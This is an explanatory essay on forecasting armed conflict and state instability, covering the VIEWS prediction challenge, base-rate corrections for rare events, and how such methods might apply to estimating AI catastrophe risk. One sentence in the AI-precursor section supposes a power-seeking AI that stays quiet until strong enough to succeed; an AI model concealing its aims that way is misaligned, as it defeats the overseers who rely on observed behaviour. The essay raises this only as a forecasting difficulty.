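VIEWS, the Uppsala and Oslo system that predicts deaths in conflict, has run two public competitions. In the first, participants forecast how much violence in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models did worse than a benchmark that always predicted no change. Some beat it, but even very sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of violence in previously peaceful places.

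The organisers thought the scoring was partly to blame. The first competition asked for a single number for each place and month, so forecasters couldn't express a small chance of many deaths. Hegre and colleagues compare two forecasts. One gives a 99% chance of no deaths and a 1% chance of 120, which averages 1.2 deaths. The other gives a 40% chance of no deaths and a 60% chance of one, which averages 0.6. The averages differ by less than one death, but an aid agency would want to treat the two forecasts very differently.

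Teams in the second competition therefore submitted a probability distribution, expressed as up to 1,000 possible death counts for each place and month. Thirteen teams had entered 23 models by the deadline, according to PRIO. They used data up to April 2024 to forecast deaths in conflicts involving a state for each month from July 2024 to June 2025. Teams could forecast for every country or for 13,110 grid cells covering Africa and the Middle East, each about 55 km across near the equator. In the historical data, 87% of country-months and 99% of cell-months had no deaths.

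The main scoring rule, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), extends the Brier score to counts. For whole numbers of deaths it is:

CRPS = Σ [F(x) − O(x)]², summed over x = 0, 1, 2 and so on

F(x) is the forecast probability of x deaths or fewer, and O(x) is 1 if the actual number was x or fewer and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecast gives a 90% chance of no deaths and a 10% chance of exactly 10. If nobody dies, it scores 10 × 0.1², or 0.1. If 10 people die, it scores 10 × 0.9², or 8.1. A forecast that gives a 100% chance of no deaths would score 0 if nobody dies and 10 if 10 people die.

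If the 10% is exactly right, the first forecast averages 0.9 and the forecast of certain peace averages 1.0. The perfectly calibrated forecast is therefore only a tenth better than one that uses no information, because even real skill makes little difference to the score when deaths are this rare.

The competition used two further measures. One rewards placing a high probability on the correct range of deaths, out of 11 ranges from zero to more than 1,000. The other rewards narrow 90% intervals but heavily penalises outcomes that fall outside them. An independent committee that included Philip Schrodt was also to consider qualities such as originality. It planned to give about equal weight to the live year and to retrospective forecasts for 2018–2023, so its verdict would only partly reflect live accuracy.

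### How the entries did against last year's deaths

The hardest benchmark to beat, which VIEWS calls Conflictology, uses no variables or theory. Its grid version takes the deaths in a cell in each of the last 12 months of data and treats these 12 numbers as equally likely outcomes for any future month. According to PRIO, Conflictology led the overall live rankings for both countries and grid cells as of February 2025. The model in *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which moves countries between states of conflict with estimated probabilities, was close behind in the country ranking.

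The final results were better for at least one team. Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025), in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, report that their models finished first among all contributions at grid level in VIEWS's evaluation of the live forecasts. The organisers supplied Conflictology as a benchmark, not a contribution, so this ranking doesn't show whether the models also beat it. The competition closed with an event for participants in 2025, according to PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), and VIEWS keeps the monthly and overall scores on a public leaderboard.

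One year of live forecasts is weak evidence about either side. The retrospective forecasts by Mittermaier and colleagues show how much the comparison can vary between years. The table gives the average CRPS at grid level.

| Year | Always predicting zero | Conflictology | Mittermaier and colleagues' global model | Model's improvement on zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.130 | 10% |
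| 2019 | 0.115 | 0.118 | 0.101 | 12% |
| 2020 | 0.132 | 0.128 | 0.118 | 11% |
| 2021 | 0.940 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 2% |
| 2022 | 1.138 | 1.142 | 1.127 | 1% |
| 2023 | 0.224 | 0.524 | 0.215 | 4% |

The score for always predicting zero equals the average number of deaths per cell each month, so deaths were roughly eight times as high in 2022 as in 2018. In the two deadliest years, the model improved on always predicting zero by only 1% or 2%. Conflictology did worse than the zero forecast in four of the six years. Its 2023 score was more than twice as bad, because it projected the previous year's violence forward. Yet the same benchmark was leading the live competition in early 2025. Which simple rule scores well seems to depend on whether the year's wars resemble those of the year before.

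Mittermaier and colleagues simulated forecasts of varying accuracy and found that small gaps in the score probably reflect sizeable gaps in performance, which fits the arithmetic of the invented example. When they ranked the models only on countries and years with some violence, their own model clearly beat the benchmarks. That answers part of the worry, but a forecaster can't know in advance which countries will have violence.

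### Continuing wars and new ones

The Conflictology benchmark cannot predict a new war. It gives a cell a 100% chance of deaths in each future month if the cell had deaths in all 12 previous months, and a 0% chance if it had none. Its recall for violence after a year without deaths is therefore always zero. It could lead the rankings despite this flaw only because the scores depend so heavily on wars that are already under way.

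A forecaster who got the death tolls of a few ongoing wars roughly right could still score well while missing every new conflict. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025) tabulates conflict deaths from August 2024 to July 2025, almost the same period as the live competition. There were 57,166 in Ukraine, 17,427 in Israel and Palestine, 14,537 in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 10,506 in Sudan. All four places were at war before the period began, and together they account for nearly 100,000 deaths.

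Forecasts of new violence have scored much worse. The models of Baillie and colleagues, which forecast only onsets, had an average precision of about 0.08 after 2000. Mittermaier and colleagues describe a cell in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, where more than 99% of the 1,000 draws in their 2018 forecasts were zero, but a significant number of people then died. Their model assigned at least a small chance of violence everywhere, which Conflictology doesn't. It also predicted where violence would happen better than when. PITF's model, with its two-year horizon, was weak on timing too.

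The published comparisons offer little evidence on whether models could have predicted the two largest new wars of recent years. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares a new model with forecasts that VIEWS issued live in 2022 and 2023. Those grid forecasts covered only Africa and the Middle East, so they can't be used to test whether VIEWS could have predicted Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. PITF's model can't be tested on the invasion either, because its definitions cover civil wars and regime changes, not invasions by another state.

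The area includes Sudan, where fighting broke out in Khartoum in April 2023. That falls within the comparison's third period, which runs from January to June 2023, with data up to December 2022. But a score averaged over thousands of mostly peaceful cells can't show whether the forecasts for Khartoum rose beforehand. That would require a case study like the one on Yemen, comparing each month's forecast with what was known at the time.

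Studies of this kind also give the newer model an advantage. The VIEWS forecasts in *The geometry of conflict* were live and designed for horizons of up to 36 months, while the competing model was built later and tested on six-month periods. *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* also uses past VIEWS forecasts as the benchmark for a newer model tested on a year that had already ended. If a new model wins such a comparison, the fair next step is to publish its forecasts for the coming year.

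Live forecasts are also hard to judge because people may act on them. The British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS forecasts, but PRIO reports that political sensitivities mean it rarely learns how. If a warning led a government to prevent a war, the forecast would count as a false alarm. Nothing suggests that this has happened often enough to distort the scores, but nobody can rule it out without knowing who acted on which forecasts.

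### Language models as forecasters

Language models are harder to test on past conflicts than statistical models are. A language model's training text may include news reports on the war it is supposed to predict, and this is difficult to rule out. Asking only about events that have not happened yet avoids the problem.

*ForecastBench* (2024) tests forecasters on a regularly updated set of 1,000 automatically generated questions whose answers are unknown when the forecasts are submitted. On a random subset, expert human forecasters beat the best language model of the time. That result is more than two years old, and language models have since improved so much that it is a poor guide to what current ones can do.

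According to Epoch AI, some of the benchmark's questions come from ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, while others come from economic and financial data or from prediction markets. A model's overall score therefore mixes its skill at forecasting violence with its skill at forecasting share prices. Comparing language models with VIEWS or PITF would require their scores on the conflict questions alone, with countries already at war separated from countries at peace. Without that separation, a language model could score well the way Conflictology does, by predicting that last year's wars will continue.

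## How much does the base rate decide, and what can replace it for AI catastrophe?

Changing the base rate can greatly change the probabilities a model produces, but it doesn't change how the model ranks countries. Instability forecasters learned this from a mistake by the State Failure Task Force, PITF's predecessor, which put Brazil's risk of state failure at 72% when its own model implied 11%. AI catastrophe has no observed base rate with which to correct a model's probabilities. Estimates based on the number of years or systems without a catastrophe range from about 1% to 50% a year, depending on what counts as a trial. Extrapolating from smaller events is more promising, but it requires a measurable link between those events and the catastrophe.

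### The State Failure Task Force's error

To save work, the Task Force collected data on every state failure but on only a random sample of the country-years without one. PITF later used this case-control method too. Failures are much more common in such data than in the world, so a regression fitted to the data gives probabilities that hold only within the sample, but the Task Force reported them as the risks of real countries.

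*Improving Forecasts of State Failure* (King and Zeng, 2001), the first independent scholarly evaluation of the project, found that the Task Force's forecast probabilities were far too high. *State Failure* (King, 2005) gives two examples. The Task Force reported a probability of 0.72 for Brazil, but its model, correctly interpreted, gave 0.11. For Somalia, it reported 0.45 instead of 0.04.

King and Zeng also criticised the project's claims about causes and accuracy, but they called its data the best and most carefully collected on the subject. Of their five improvements to the model, correcting for the sampling changed the results most, more than replacing the regression with neural networks or adding variables.

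### How the correction works

The correction is simplest in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Take 1,000 country-years at PITF's base rate of 1.9%, so 19 with an onset and 981 without. A sample in which onsets make up 25% keeps all 19 and three times as many of the others, which is 57. Each quiet country-year in the sample therefore stands for about 17 real ones (981/57 = 17.2). If the selection was random, this holds for every kind of country, so the real odds of an onset are always 17 times lower than the odds in the sample. In general:

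corrected odds = model's odds × (population odds of failure ÷ sample odds of failure)

Here the population odds are 0.019/0.981, or 0.0194, and the sample odds are 0.25/0.75, or 0.333. The correction multiplies the model's odds by the ratio of population odds to sample odds, which is 0.058, or 1/17.2. If the model gives a country a 50% risk, its odds are 1, the corrected odds are 0.058 and the corrected probability is 0.058/1.058, or 5.5%.

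| Model's probability | Model's odds | Corrected odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.0065 | 0.6% |
| 25% | 0.33 | 0.019 | 1.9% |
| 50% | 1 | 0.058 | 5.5% |
| 75% | 3 | 0.17 | 15% |
| 90% | 9 | 0.52 | 34% |

The figures for Brazil and Somalia imply a divisor of about 21 instead of 17. A divisor of 21 would fit a base rate of about 1.6% if failures made up a quarter of the Task Force's original sample.

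In a logistic regression, the whole correction consists of subtracting one number from the constant term. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give that number as:

ln [ ((1 − τ)/τ) × (ȳ/(1 − ȳ)) ]

τ is the share of events in the population and ȳ is their share in the sample. In the example it is ln 17.2, or about 2.8. Every country's score falls by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change, and a forecaster who checked only the ranking would never discover the error.

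The error did matter for deciding which countries to flag. If missing a failure is C times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to flag a country when its probability exceeds 1/(1 + C). The Task Force used a cut-off of 0.26, which suggests it judged a missed failure to be about three times as bad as a false alarm. King and Zeng calculated that the corrected cut-off was 0.016, which treats a missed failure as about 60 times as bad. They noted that even 60 might be too low for the people living in these countries, but the Task Force may well have intended a ratio of three.

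### What the Task Force did afterwards

The Task Force's later work adopted the correction. Goldstone and colleagues warn in their 2010 article that the scores from their matched samples are not estimates of risk. They adjusted the model to the true share of onsets before ranking the world's countries, citing King and Zeng. The adjustment could not change any year's ranking, so the model's success in the 1995–2004 test is not evidence that its corrected probabilities were right. Goldstone's 2008 guidance for policymakers had repeated the old mistake of treating the sample's onset rate as the real one.

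The formula also has a condition that PITF's sample doesn't fully meet. King and Zeng require that the cases with the event and the cases without it each be a random or complete selection. In their example of a bad design, a study compares a hospital's liver cancer patients with a random selection of Americans. The patients differ not only in having the disease but also in having sought medical care and got the right tests. PITF required seven quiet years for every control, which excluded the shakier countries that avoided a crisis, and changing the constant term can't correct for their absence.

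Even a perfect correction requires the base rate of the period being forecast. Onsets became much rarer over the decades PITF studied, and halving the base rate roughly halves every low predicted probability.

King and Zeng also show that ordinary logistic regression tends to underestimate the probability of rare events in small datasets. In a simplified case, their formula implies that the logarithm of the estimated odds is too low by about 1/(2k), where k is the number of events in the data. The estimated odds are about 2.5% too low with 20 events, which hardly matters, but 22% too low with two. With no events, the formula divides by zero, and the regression would estimate zero risk for every case.

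### Zero catastrophes in how many trials?

There are two standard ways to infer an event's probability from a record in which it has never happened. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of an event on the next trial as 1/(n + 2) after n trials without one, assuming that every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely before the first trial. The rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n per trial, because if the probability were higher, the chance of n trials without an event would be less than 5%. After 1,000 safe flights of a new aircraft, Laplace's rule puts the risk of a crash on the next flight at about 0.1%, and the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%.

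What counts as a trial is much less clear for AI than for aviation, where each flight is one. The table shows how the definition of a trial affects the estimated chance, as of late 2026, of a catastrophe in the next year. The upper limits are calculated exactly because 3/n is a poor approximation when the number of trials, n, is small.

| What counts as a trial | Trials so far | Laplace's rule, next year | 95% upper limit, next year |
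|---|---|---|---|
| A year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field | 70 | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| A year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 | 4 | 17% | 53% |
| A month since the release of ChatGPT | 48 | 20% | 53% |
| A conversation with a chatbot, if next year has as many as all earlier years together | Billions | 50% | 95% |

Counting the same four years in months makes little difference, but moving the start date from 1956 to 2022 raises the estimate twelvefold. Neither start date is obviously right. The computers of 1956 couldn't have caused a catastrophe, so the absence of one in those years is very weak evidence about current systems. Starting in 2022 leaves only four yearly trials, and the systems of 2026 are much more capable than those of 2022.

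The 50% figure is absurd because of Laplace's starting assumption. Applied to conversations, that assumption makes a world in which half of all chats end in catastrophe as likely as one in which almost none do. The 95% upper limit doesn't depend on this assumption. It is that high because a clean record is weak evidence about a coming year with as much exposure as the whole record.

The estimates people argue about are far below these limits. Carlsmith's original 5% by 2070 works out at about 0.1% a year if the risk is constant. By the rule of three, it would take nearly 3,000 years without a catastrophe to reject a risk that small, so the absence of one so far neither refutes nor confirms Carlsmith's estimate. The record is even weaker evidence about human extinction, because nobody would survive to record one and the count would always be zero.

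### Which past events are comparable?

An alternative is to borrow a base rate from similar past events. But any event belongs to many groups, and each group gives a different probability. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's name for this, the problem of the reference class. Instability forecasters face it too, since a poor partial democracy in West Africa can be grouped with all countries, with other West African countries or with other partial democracies.

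One of several candidate reference classes for AI catastrophe is accidents in complex engineered systems. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) take inspiration from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, which estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by splitting it into smaller, observable failures and giving each a probability. But this method assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt this holds for language models, which operate in open-ended settings and can make errors that are hard to notice.

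The natural comparison for deliberate misuse of AI is past attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds a sharp difference between cyberattacks and biological attacks. Analysts of cyberattacks can draw on databases of software vulnerabilities, breach reports and tests against real targets. Deliberate biological attacks have been very few, and their perpetrators, agents and methods of spread varied widely. The modern base rate of successful, sophisticated biological attacks is effectively zero, so analysts have to estimate how likely a hypothetical attacker is to succeed at each step, with no data to correct a wrong estimate.

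Other comparisons are much broader. The computer scientist Stuart Russell compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, whose survival now depends on a more intelligent species. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed societies gradually and left people in control. The gorilla comparison suggests a high risk and the technology comparison a low one, so the choice between them largely determines the conclusion.

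*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) rejects all such comparisons, arguing that AI catastrophe has no precedents or close analogies. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that there may be harms nobody has imagined yet, and that standard probability theory can assign probabilities only to events someone can describe. A forecaster can partly answer the second objection by setting aside some probability for everything not on the list, as Carlsmith does in adding a percentage point or two, though how much to set aside is still a guess.

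*A Unifying Perspective* argues instead that the reference class problem is not really a problem. It says that people construct probabilities with models, so we should expect different groupings to give different numbers. This is a reasonable answer for instability forecasting, where researchers can try several groupings and keep the one that forecasts best. It doesn't help much with AI catastrophe, because there are no outcomes to test the groupings against.

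The choice of reference class matters as much here as it did for Brazil. If what we know about current AI systems multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten, compared with a typical member of the reference class, a base rate of 1% becomes 9%, one of 0.1% becomes 1%, and one of 0.001% becomes 0.01%. Published estimates vary at least this much. *The Economics of p(doom)* reports figures of about 10–25% from the heads of leading AI companies and below 0.01% from the computer scientist Yann LeCun. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes such numbers to each person's own assessment of factors like AI timelines and the difficulty of alignment, not to a standard method.

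When the population's share of events is unknown, King and Zeng suggest entering a range for it, which produces a range of probabilities. An AI risk modeller could do the same, using several reference classes to set the range for the base rate. The resulting range of probabilities would be wide, but readers could see how much of the answer came from the base rate and how much from evidence about AI.

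### How to estimate the chance of a decisive vote

Statisticians have had some success with events that have never occurred. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, estimated the chance that a single vote decides a US presidential election. They split the event in two:

P(your vote decides) = P(your state ties) × P(your state decides the election, given that it ties)

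For the first part, they used a forecasting model fitted to elections from 1948 to 1988. The model gives a probability distribution of vote shares for each state, and dividing the height of that distribution at exactly 50% by the number of voters gives the chance of a tie. For the second part, they assumed the state had tied, refitted the model with that assumption and simulated the other 49 states.

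The refitting matters because a tie in one state is evidence about the others. Utah is strongly Republican, so if it ties, the Republicans are probably losing badly across the country and Utah's electoral votes are unlikely to decide the election. The model captures this by including errors that affect whole regions or the nation. For 1992, the estimated chance that a single vote would decide the presidential election was about 1 in 10 million in a typical state and 1 in 3.5 million in Vermont.

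Earlier researchers mostly used theory alone, often treating voters as independent coin flips. In a state with two million voters that is expected to split evenly, coin flips would produce a tie about once in 1,800 elections. Real forecasts are uncertain by about five percentage points, which lowers the chance of a tie to about 1 in 250,000. If the expected share is 52%, the coin-flip model makes a tie practically impossible, while the forecast-based estimate hardly changes. Assuming independence therefore causes huge errors in both directions.

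Gelman and colleagues also checked their reasoning against close elections. Of 20,597 elections to the US House of Representatives between 1900 and 1992, 585 had a margin below 1,000 votes, 293 below 500, 49 below 100 and six below 10. The counts fall roughly in proportion to the margin, so it is reasonable to extrapolate to a single vote. That gives about half an election in 20,597, or about a 1 in 41,000 chance that one vote decides a randomly chosen House race.

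The method works well here because a tie differs from an ordinary close result only in the number of votes. Analysts can also test the forecasting model on every election, not just close ones. The method is less reliable where data are thin. In landslides such as 1972, the estimated chance of a decisive vote fell to around one in hundreds of millions, and Gelman and colleagues trust these figures less because they depend on how the model treats extreme outcomes.

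### Which AI precursors can be counted?

To apply this to AI, an analyst would need precursors with known frequencies and a tested way to estimate the probability of catastrophe from them. Incident reports are the obvious source, but most lack a denominator. If reported incidents doubled in a year while the use of AI tripled, reported incidents per use would have fallen by a third. The rise in reports could also reflect more attention from journalists. Instability researchers avoided much of this problem by applying one definition to every country in every year. AI has nothing comparable yet. The MIT AI Risk Repository, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, catalogues possible as well as observed risks and has many overlapping entries, so counting its entries wouldn't give a frequency.

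Near misses are even harder to count. Officials publish the margin of every House election, whether or not it was close. An AI developer that stops a system from doing something dangerous may be the only one who knows, and may decide not to disclose the incident.

Evaluation results do have a denominator, because the testers know how many attempts they made. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites 2026 work by Folkerts and colleagues, who built cyber ranges, practice networks where AI models attempt multi-step attacks. Such tests show how often a model completes each step. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* calculates risk as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm, and the tests bear only on the chance of success. They don't show how many people will try an attack, or how a model would perform against active defenders. Still, of the three kinds of precursor, evaluation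 results come closest to a usable frequency, at least for cyberattacks.

Having more precursors doesn't by itself tighten the estimate of how many catastrophes to expect a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there have been 20 serious incidents a year for four years and none became a catastrophe. By the rule of three, the chance that such an incident becomes one could be as high as 3/80, which allows 0.75 catastrophes a year. With 200 incidents a year, the limit per incident would fall to 3/800, but there would be ten times as many incidents, so the yearly limit would still be 0.75. In both cases, the yearly limit is three divided by the number of years without a catastrophe.

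A severity scale could overcome this limit, as the winning margin did for elections. Suppose each year brings 100 AI incidents that cost at least $1 million, 20 that cost at least $10 million and four that cost at least $100 million. Each tenfold rise in cost makes incidents five times rarer. If that pattern continued, incidents costing at least $1 trillion, the threshold in Carlsmith's fourth premise, would occur about 0.006 times a year. But if each further tenfold rise made them ten times rarer, the figure would be 0.0004, and the three counts can't rule that out.

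This kind of extrapolation is most plausible for misuse, where a catastrophic cyberattack might be a larger version of attacks that already happen. It is much less plausible for the loss of control that worries Carlsmith. A system that seeks power might cause no visible trouble until it was strong enough to succeed. In that case, forecasters could learn almost nothing about the chance of a large incident from the frequency of small ones.

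## Which variables improved forecasts, and which only looked important?

A few variables account for most of the accuracy of instability forecasts: a country's regime type, its infant mortality or income, and how recently it had a conflict. Dozens of others added little or nothing, including some with statistically significant links to civil war. The useful variables mostly show which countries are at risk, while news reports have helped more with predicting when a crisis will come. The makers of AI risk models have no outcomes to test their models' steps against, so they have to choose steps by other criteria, and the record of instability forecasting suggests three.

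### Why a significant variable can be useless for forecasting

For years, researchers judged possible causes of civil war mainly by statistical significance. A variable is significant if chance alone would rarely produce a link as strong as the one in the data. With enough data, even a very weak link is significant. In a made-up example, 7,500 country-years are split evenly between mountainous and flat countries, with 90 civil war onsets in the mountainous half and 60 in the flat half. Chance would produce a gap that large only about 1% of the time, so terrain is a significant predictor. But the annual risk is 2.4% in mountainous countries and 1.6% in flat ones, and a ranking by terrain alone has an AUC of 0.55, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

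In *The perils of policy by p-value*, Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010) tested whether statistically significant variables improved predictions in two of the most influential models of civil war. Fearon and Laitin's 2003 model used variables such as income, population, mountainous terrain, oil exports and ethnic diversity. Collier and Hoeffler's 2004 model used variables such as commodity exports, schooling and the time since the last conflict. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke removed one variable at a time and compared the change in each model's accuracy with the variable's statistical significance. They concluded that significance can be a very misleading guide to what helps predict civil wars.

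Their procedure also has a weakness. If two variables carry the same information, removing either one hardly affects the model's forecasts, although removing both might ruin them.

Both models rank cases better than guessing. Kindel (2016), in *Prediction and cross validation*, split each model's data at random into four parts and tested the model on each part after fitting it to the other three. The average AUC was 0.81 for Collier and Hoeffler's model and 0.74 for Fearon and Laitin's. But a random split puts some of a country's years in the fitting data and others in the test data, which makes the test easier than forecasting later years.

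### The Fearon and Laitin model on wars after 1999

Fearon and Laitin wanted to explain civil wars, not forecast them. A 2012 opinion piece in the *New York Times* still used their article as evidence that political scientists are bad forecasters. *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future* (Ward, Metternich and colleagues, 2013) rejected that reading, but also tested how well Fearon and Laitin's model would have forecast the wars of 2000–2009.

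The test used data for 1999 to estimate each country's yearly probability of an onset, p, then calculated the chance of at least one onset within n years as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Nigeria's cumulative probability was 15% for 2000, 27% for 2001 and 54% for 2004. After an onset, a country's probability went back to its one-year level and started building up again. The test covered 1,310 country-years with 40 onsets, a base rate of 3.1%.

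| Probability needed for a flag | Onsets caught, out of 40 | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 5% | 100% |
| 30% | 2 | 29 | 5% | 6% |
| 10% | 15 | 245 | 38% | 6% |
| 5% | 24 | 495 | 60% | 5% |

At the highest threshold, the model caught two onsets, both in Nigeria, in 2004 and 2009. At the 10% threshold, it flagged about a fifth of all cases and caught 38% of the onsets. PITF's model caught 86% of onsets in 1995–2004 while flagging the same share of cases, although it had newer data for each forecast and covered more kinds of instability.

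Some of the false alarms come from how Ward and colleagues set up the test. They compared the onsets in each year with a cumulative probability, which is the chance of an onset at any time since 2000. The model therefore seemed to predict 1.9 onsets for 2000, rising to 13.1 for 2009, for a total of about 81, twice the real number. Without the accumulation, the same probabilities would have implied about 19 onsets over the decade, fewer than half the real number. Resetting a country to a low probability just after a war also conflicts with evidence that recent wars tend to restart.

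The ranking gives a fairer picture. The AUC was 0.59 in 2000, before any probabilities had built up, and 0.65 over the whole decade. The 2000 figure is very uncertain because only three onsets happened that year, but neither figure suggests that the model would have been much use to a forecaster.

### Thirty-eight variables that added nothing

Goldstone and colleagues compared Fearon and Laitin's variables with their own on the same 450 country-years, 115 of which came two years before an onset. The table gives the share of those 115, and of the other 335, that each model classified correctly.

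| Type of onset | Fearon and Laitin: onsets / controls | PITF: onsets / controls |
|---|---|---|
| All instability | 71.3% / 71.0% | 81.7% / 81.8% |
| Civil war | 68.8% / 69.0% | 81.3% / 79.3% |
| Adverse regime change | 79.2% / 79.6% | 87.5% / 88.0% |

The difference of ten percentage points meant that PITF's model made about a third fewer errors. Across all types of instability, it misclassified 21 onsets and 60 controls on average, compared with 32 and 95 for a model using Fearon and Laitin's variables. But the comparison gave PITF an advantage, because its researchers had chosen their four variables for how well they worked on this dataset, while Fearon and Laitin had chosen theirs for different data and only for civil wars.

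Much of PITF's advantage probably came from better measurement of a familiar variable, regime type. Fearon and Laitin's model uses one category for all regimes between autocracy and democracy, and in this comparison that category had 5.3 times the odds of instability of an autocracy. PITF divided these regimes into three categories, and one of them, partial democracy with factionalism, had 37.5 times the odds of a full autocracy. Fearon and Laitin's single category combined this most dangerous kind of regime with safer ones.

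Goldstone and colleagues also list 38 variables that were not significant when they added them to the model. They include ethnic diversity, the share of young people in the population, urban growth, inflation, income inequality, oil exports, trade openness, foreign aid, corruption, drought damage and mountainous terrain. Many of these variables featured in prominent theories of conflict, and the researchers wrote that they found the result unsettling.

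The variables on this list added nothing once the model had the other four, but they may still be connected with instability. Income per head is on the list, yet Baillie and colleagues found it was one of the best single predictors of instability, along with life expectancy, infant mortality and regime type. Income, life expectancy and infant mortality all measure roughly how well off a country is, so a model that has one of them gains little from the others.

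The same overlap can make a variable's significance disappear. Jetter, Mahmood and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Post-Cold-War Civil Conflict among 17 Billion Models*, used 1991 data on 175 countries to predict which would have a civil conflict by 2017. On its own, income was highly significant. After they added political rights and infant mortality, its estimated effect fell by almost two-thirds and was no longer significant. They admit they picked this example to make a point, but it shows how a researcher could truthfully report either that income matters or that it doesn't.

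Studies disagree about how much past conflict improves forecasts. PITF's list of unhelpful variables includes ethnic war in the previous 15 years and adverse regime change in the previous ten. But when Jetter and colleagues searched all possible combinations of 34 variables, past conflict was the strongest predictor. Baillie and colleagues found a smaller benefit. Their one-year model's average precision was 0.055 with regime type alone, 0.093 with infant mortality added, and 0.108 with years since the last instability also added. No fourth variable passed their test for a real improvement.

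PITF's definition of an episode probably explains part of the disagreement. PITF merged events less than five years apart, so a war that restarted after three years counted as part of the old episode, not as a new onset. This removed the quick relapses, which past conflict predicts best, from the count of onsets. Changing the definition of the outcome can therefore make an important variable useless.

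### Where conflict happens and when it starts

Mountainous terrain might help explain why one country has more wars than another, but it can't show that this year is more dangerous than last year, because it doesn't change. Political institutions and infant mortality do change, but usually slowly.

Mueller and Rauh (2016), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured how much this matters. They fitted a regression of the form:

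forecast risk = country's constant + (variables × weights)

Each country's constant reflects how prone it was to conflict over the whole period used for fitting. Mueller and Rauh then tested forecasts of civil war and of armed conflict, which requires only 25 battle deaths in a year. They scored each forecast twice on later years, once with the constant and once without it. The second score shows how well the variables capture changes within a country.

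| Variables | Civil war: AUC with constant / without | Armed conflict: AUC with constant / without |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall in Africa | 0.85 / 0.58 | 0.74 / 0.64 |
| Aid and income shocks, with political institutions | 0.87 / 0.57 | 0.77 / 0.48 |
| PITF's four variables | 0.83 / 0.64 | 0.76 / 0.48 |

Most of the accuracy came from the constants, which largely reflect where conflicts had happened before. Without them, PITF's variables still gave some indication of when civil wars would start, but they did slightly worse than guessing for armed conflict.

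Mueller and Rauh give an extreme example of how a forecast can score well without any information about timing. In 1945, a forecaster could have labelled some countries as always at war and the rest as always at peace and, with the right choice of countries, been correct more than 90% of the time. Those labels might have helped a development bank decide where to work over several decades, but they would not have helped a diplomat decide whether to act in a particular year.

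### What news reports added

Forecasters have therefore looked for data that change quickly. One source is event data, which are usually drawn from news reports and record who did what to whom and when. *The shape of things to come?* added event data to a model based on inequality between groups, because measures of grievance change little over time. The results gave some support to the idea that information on mobilisation and behaviour improves forecasts.

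Mueller and Rauh used the text of more than 700,000 articles from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Economist* to forecast. An algorithm found 15 topics in the articles, each a group of words that tend to appear together. They then calculated each topic's share of the coverage of each country in each year. They rebuilt the topics every year using only articles published by then, so that later events couldn't influence earlier forecasts.

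Changes in these shares helped predict when conflicts would start, up to two years ahead. Coverage of courts and legal proceedings, for example, tended to shrink as the risk of conflict rose, so the signal wasn't only that journalists had begun to write about violence. This method has an advantage over counting words from a list of warning signs, because nobody had to decide beforehand that courts were relevant.

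*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) extended the method to more than four million articles and monthly forecasts for about 190 countries. It defined an outbreak as a month with at least one conflict death that followed a month without any. Immediately after fighting stopped, the monthly risk that it would restart was close to 40%. That risk fell to about 0.5% after two years of peace and about 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of outbreaks came within two years of earlier violence, partly because this definition counts renewed fighting in a long war as a new outbreak whenever it follows a month without deaths.

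The "hard problem" is to forecast violence in countries that have had at least ten years of peace. Mueller and Rauh found that conflict history and news text together could forecast some of these outbreaks. They used a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. The trees tended to split countries by conflict history first and use the news further down, where history could no longer distinguish between peaceful countries. Topics such as trade and business, which are signs of lower risk, became more important there.

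This is progress on the cases that earlier models handled worst, but when the base rate is very low, the risk can remain low even after a large increase. If the news multiplied a peaceful country's monthly risk by ten, from 0.2% to 2%, 49 out of 50 such warnings would still be false alarms for that month.

Mueller and Rauh also tested the prices of 60 commodities, weighted by each country's exports. Economists have used such prices to show that changes in income can cause conflict, but the prices did not forecast outbreaks well. A real cause may have too small an effect, or operate in too few countries, to improve forecasts.

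### When a predictor contains part of the outcome

PITF's strongest predictor, factionalism, may look stronger than it is for a different reason. *The effect of political regime on civil war* (Vreeland 2008) re-examined the well-known finding that regimes in the middle of the Polity scale are the most prone to civil war. The scale's coding rules describe factional competition as frequently violent and add that extreme factionalism "may be manifested in the establishment of rival governments and in civil war". A country could therefore score in the middle of the scale because it was already violent. When Vreeland removed the parts of the scale that use the factional category, the link between mid-scale regimes and civil war disappeared.

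This is a serious objection to PITF's model, which relies on the same category. Goldstone and colleagues replied that adding direct measures of violence and protest had hardly changed their results, and concluded that factionalism reflects polarised relations among political elites.

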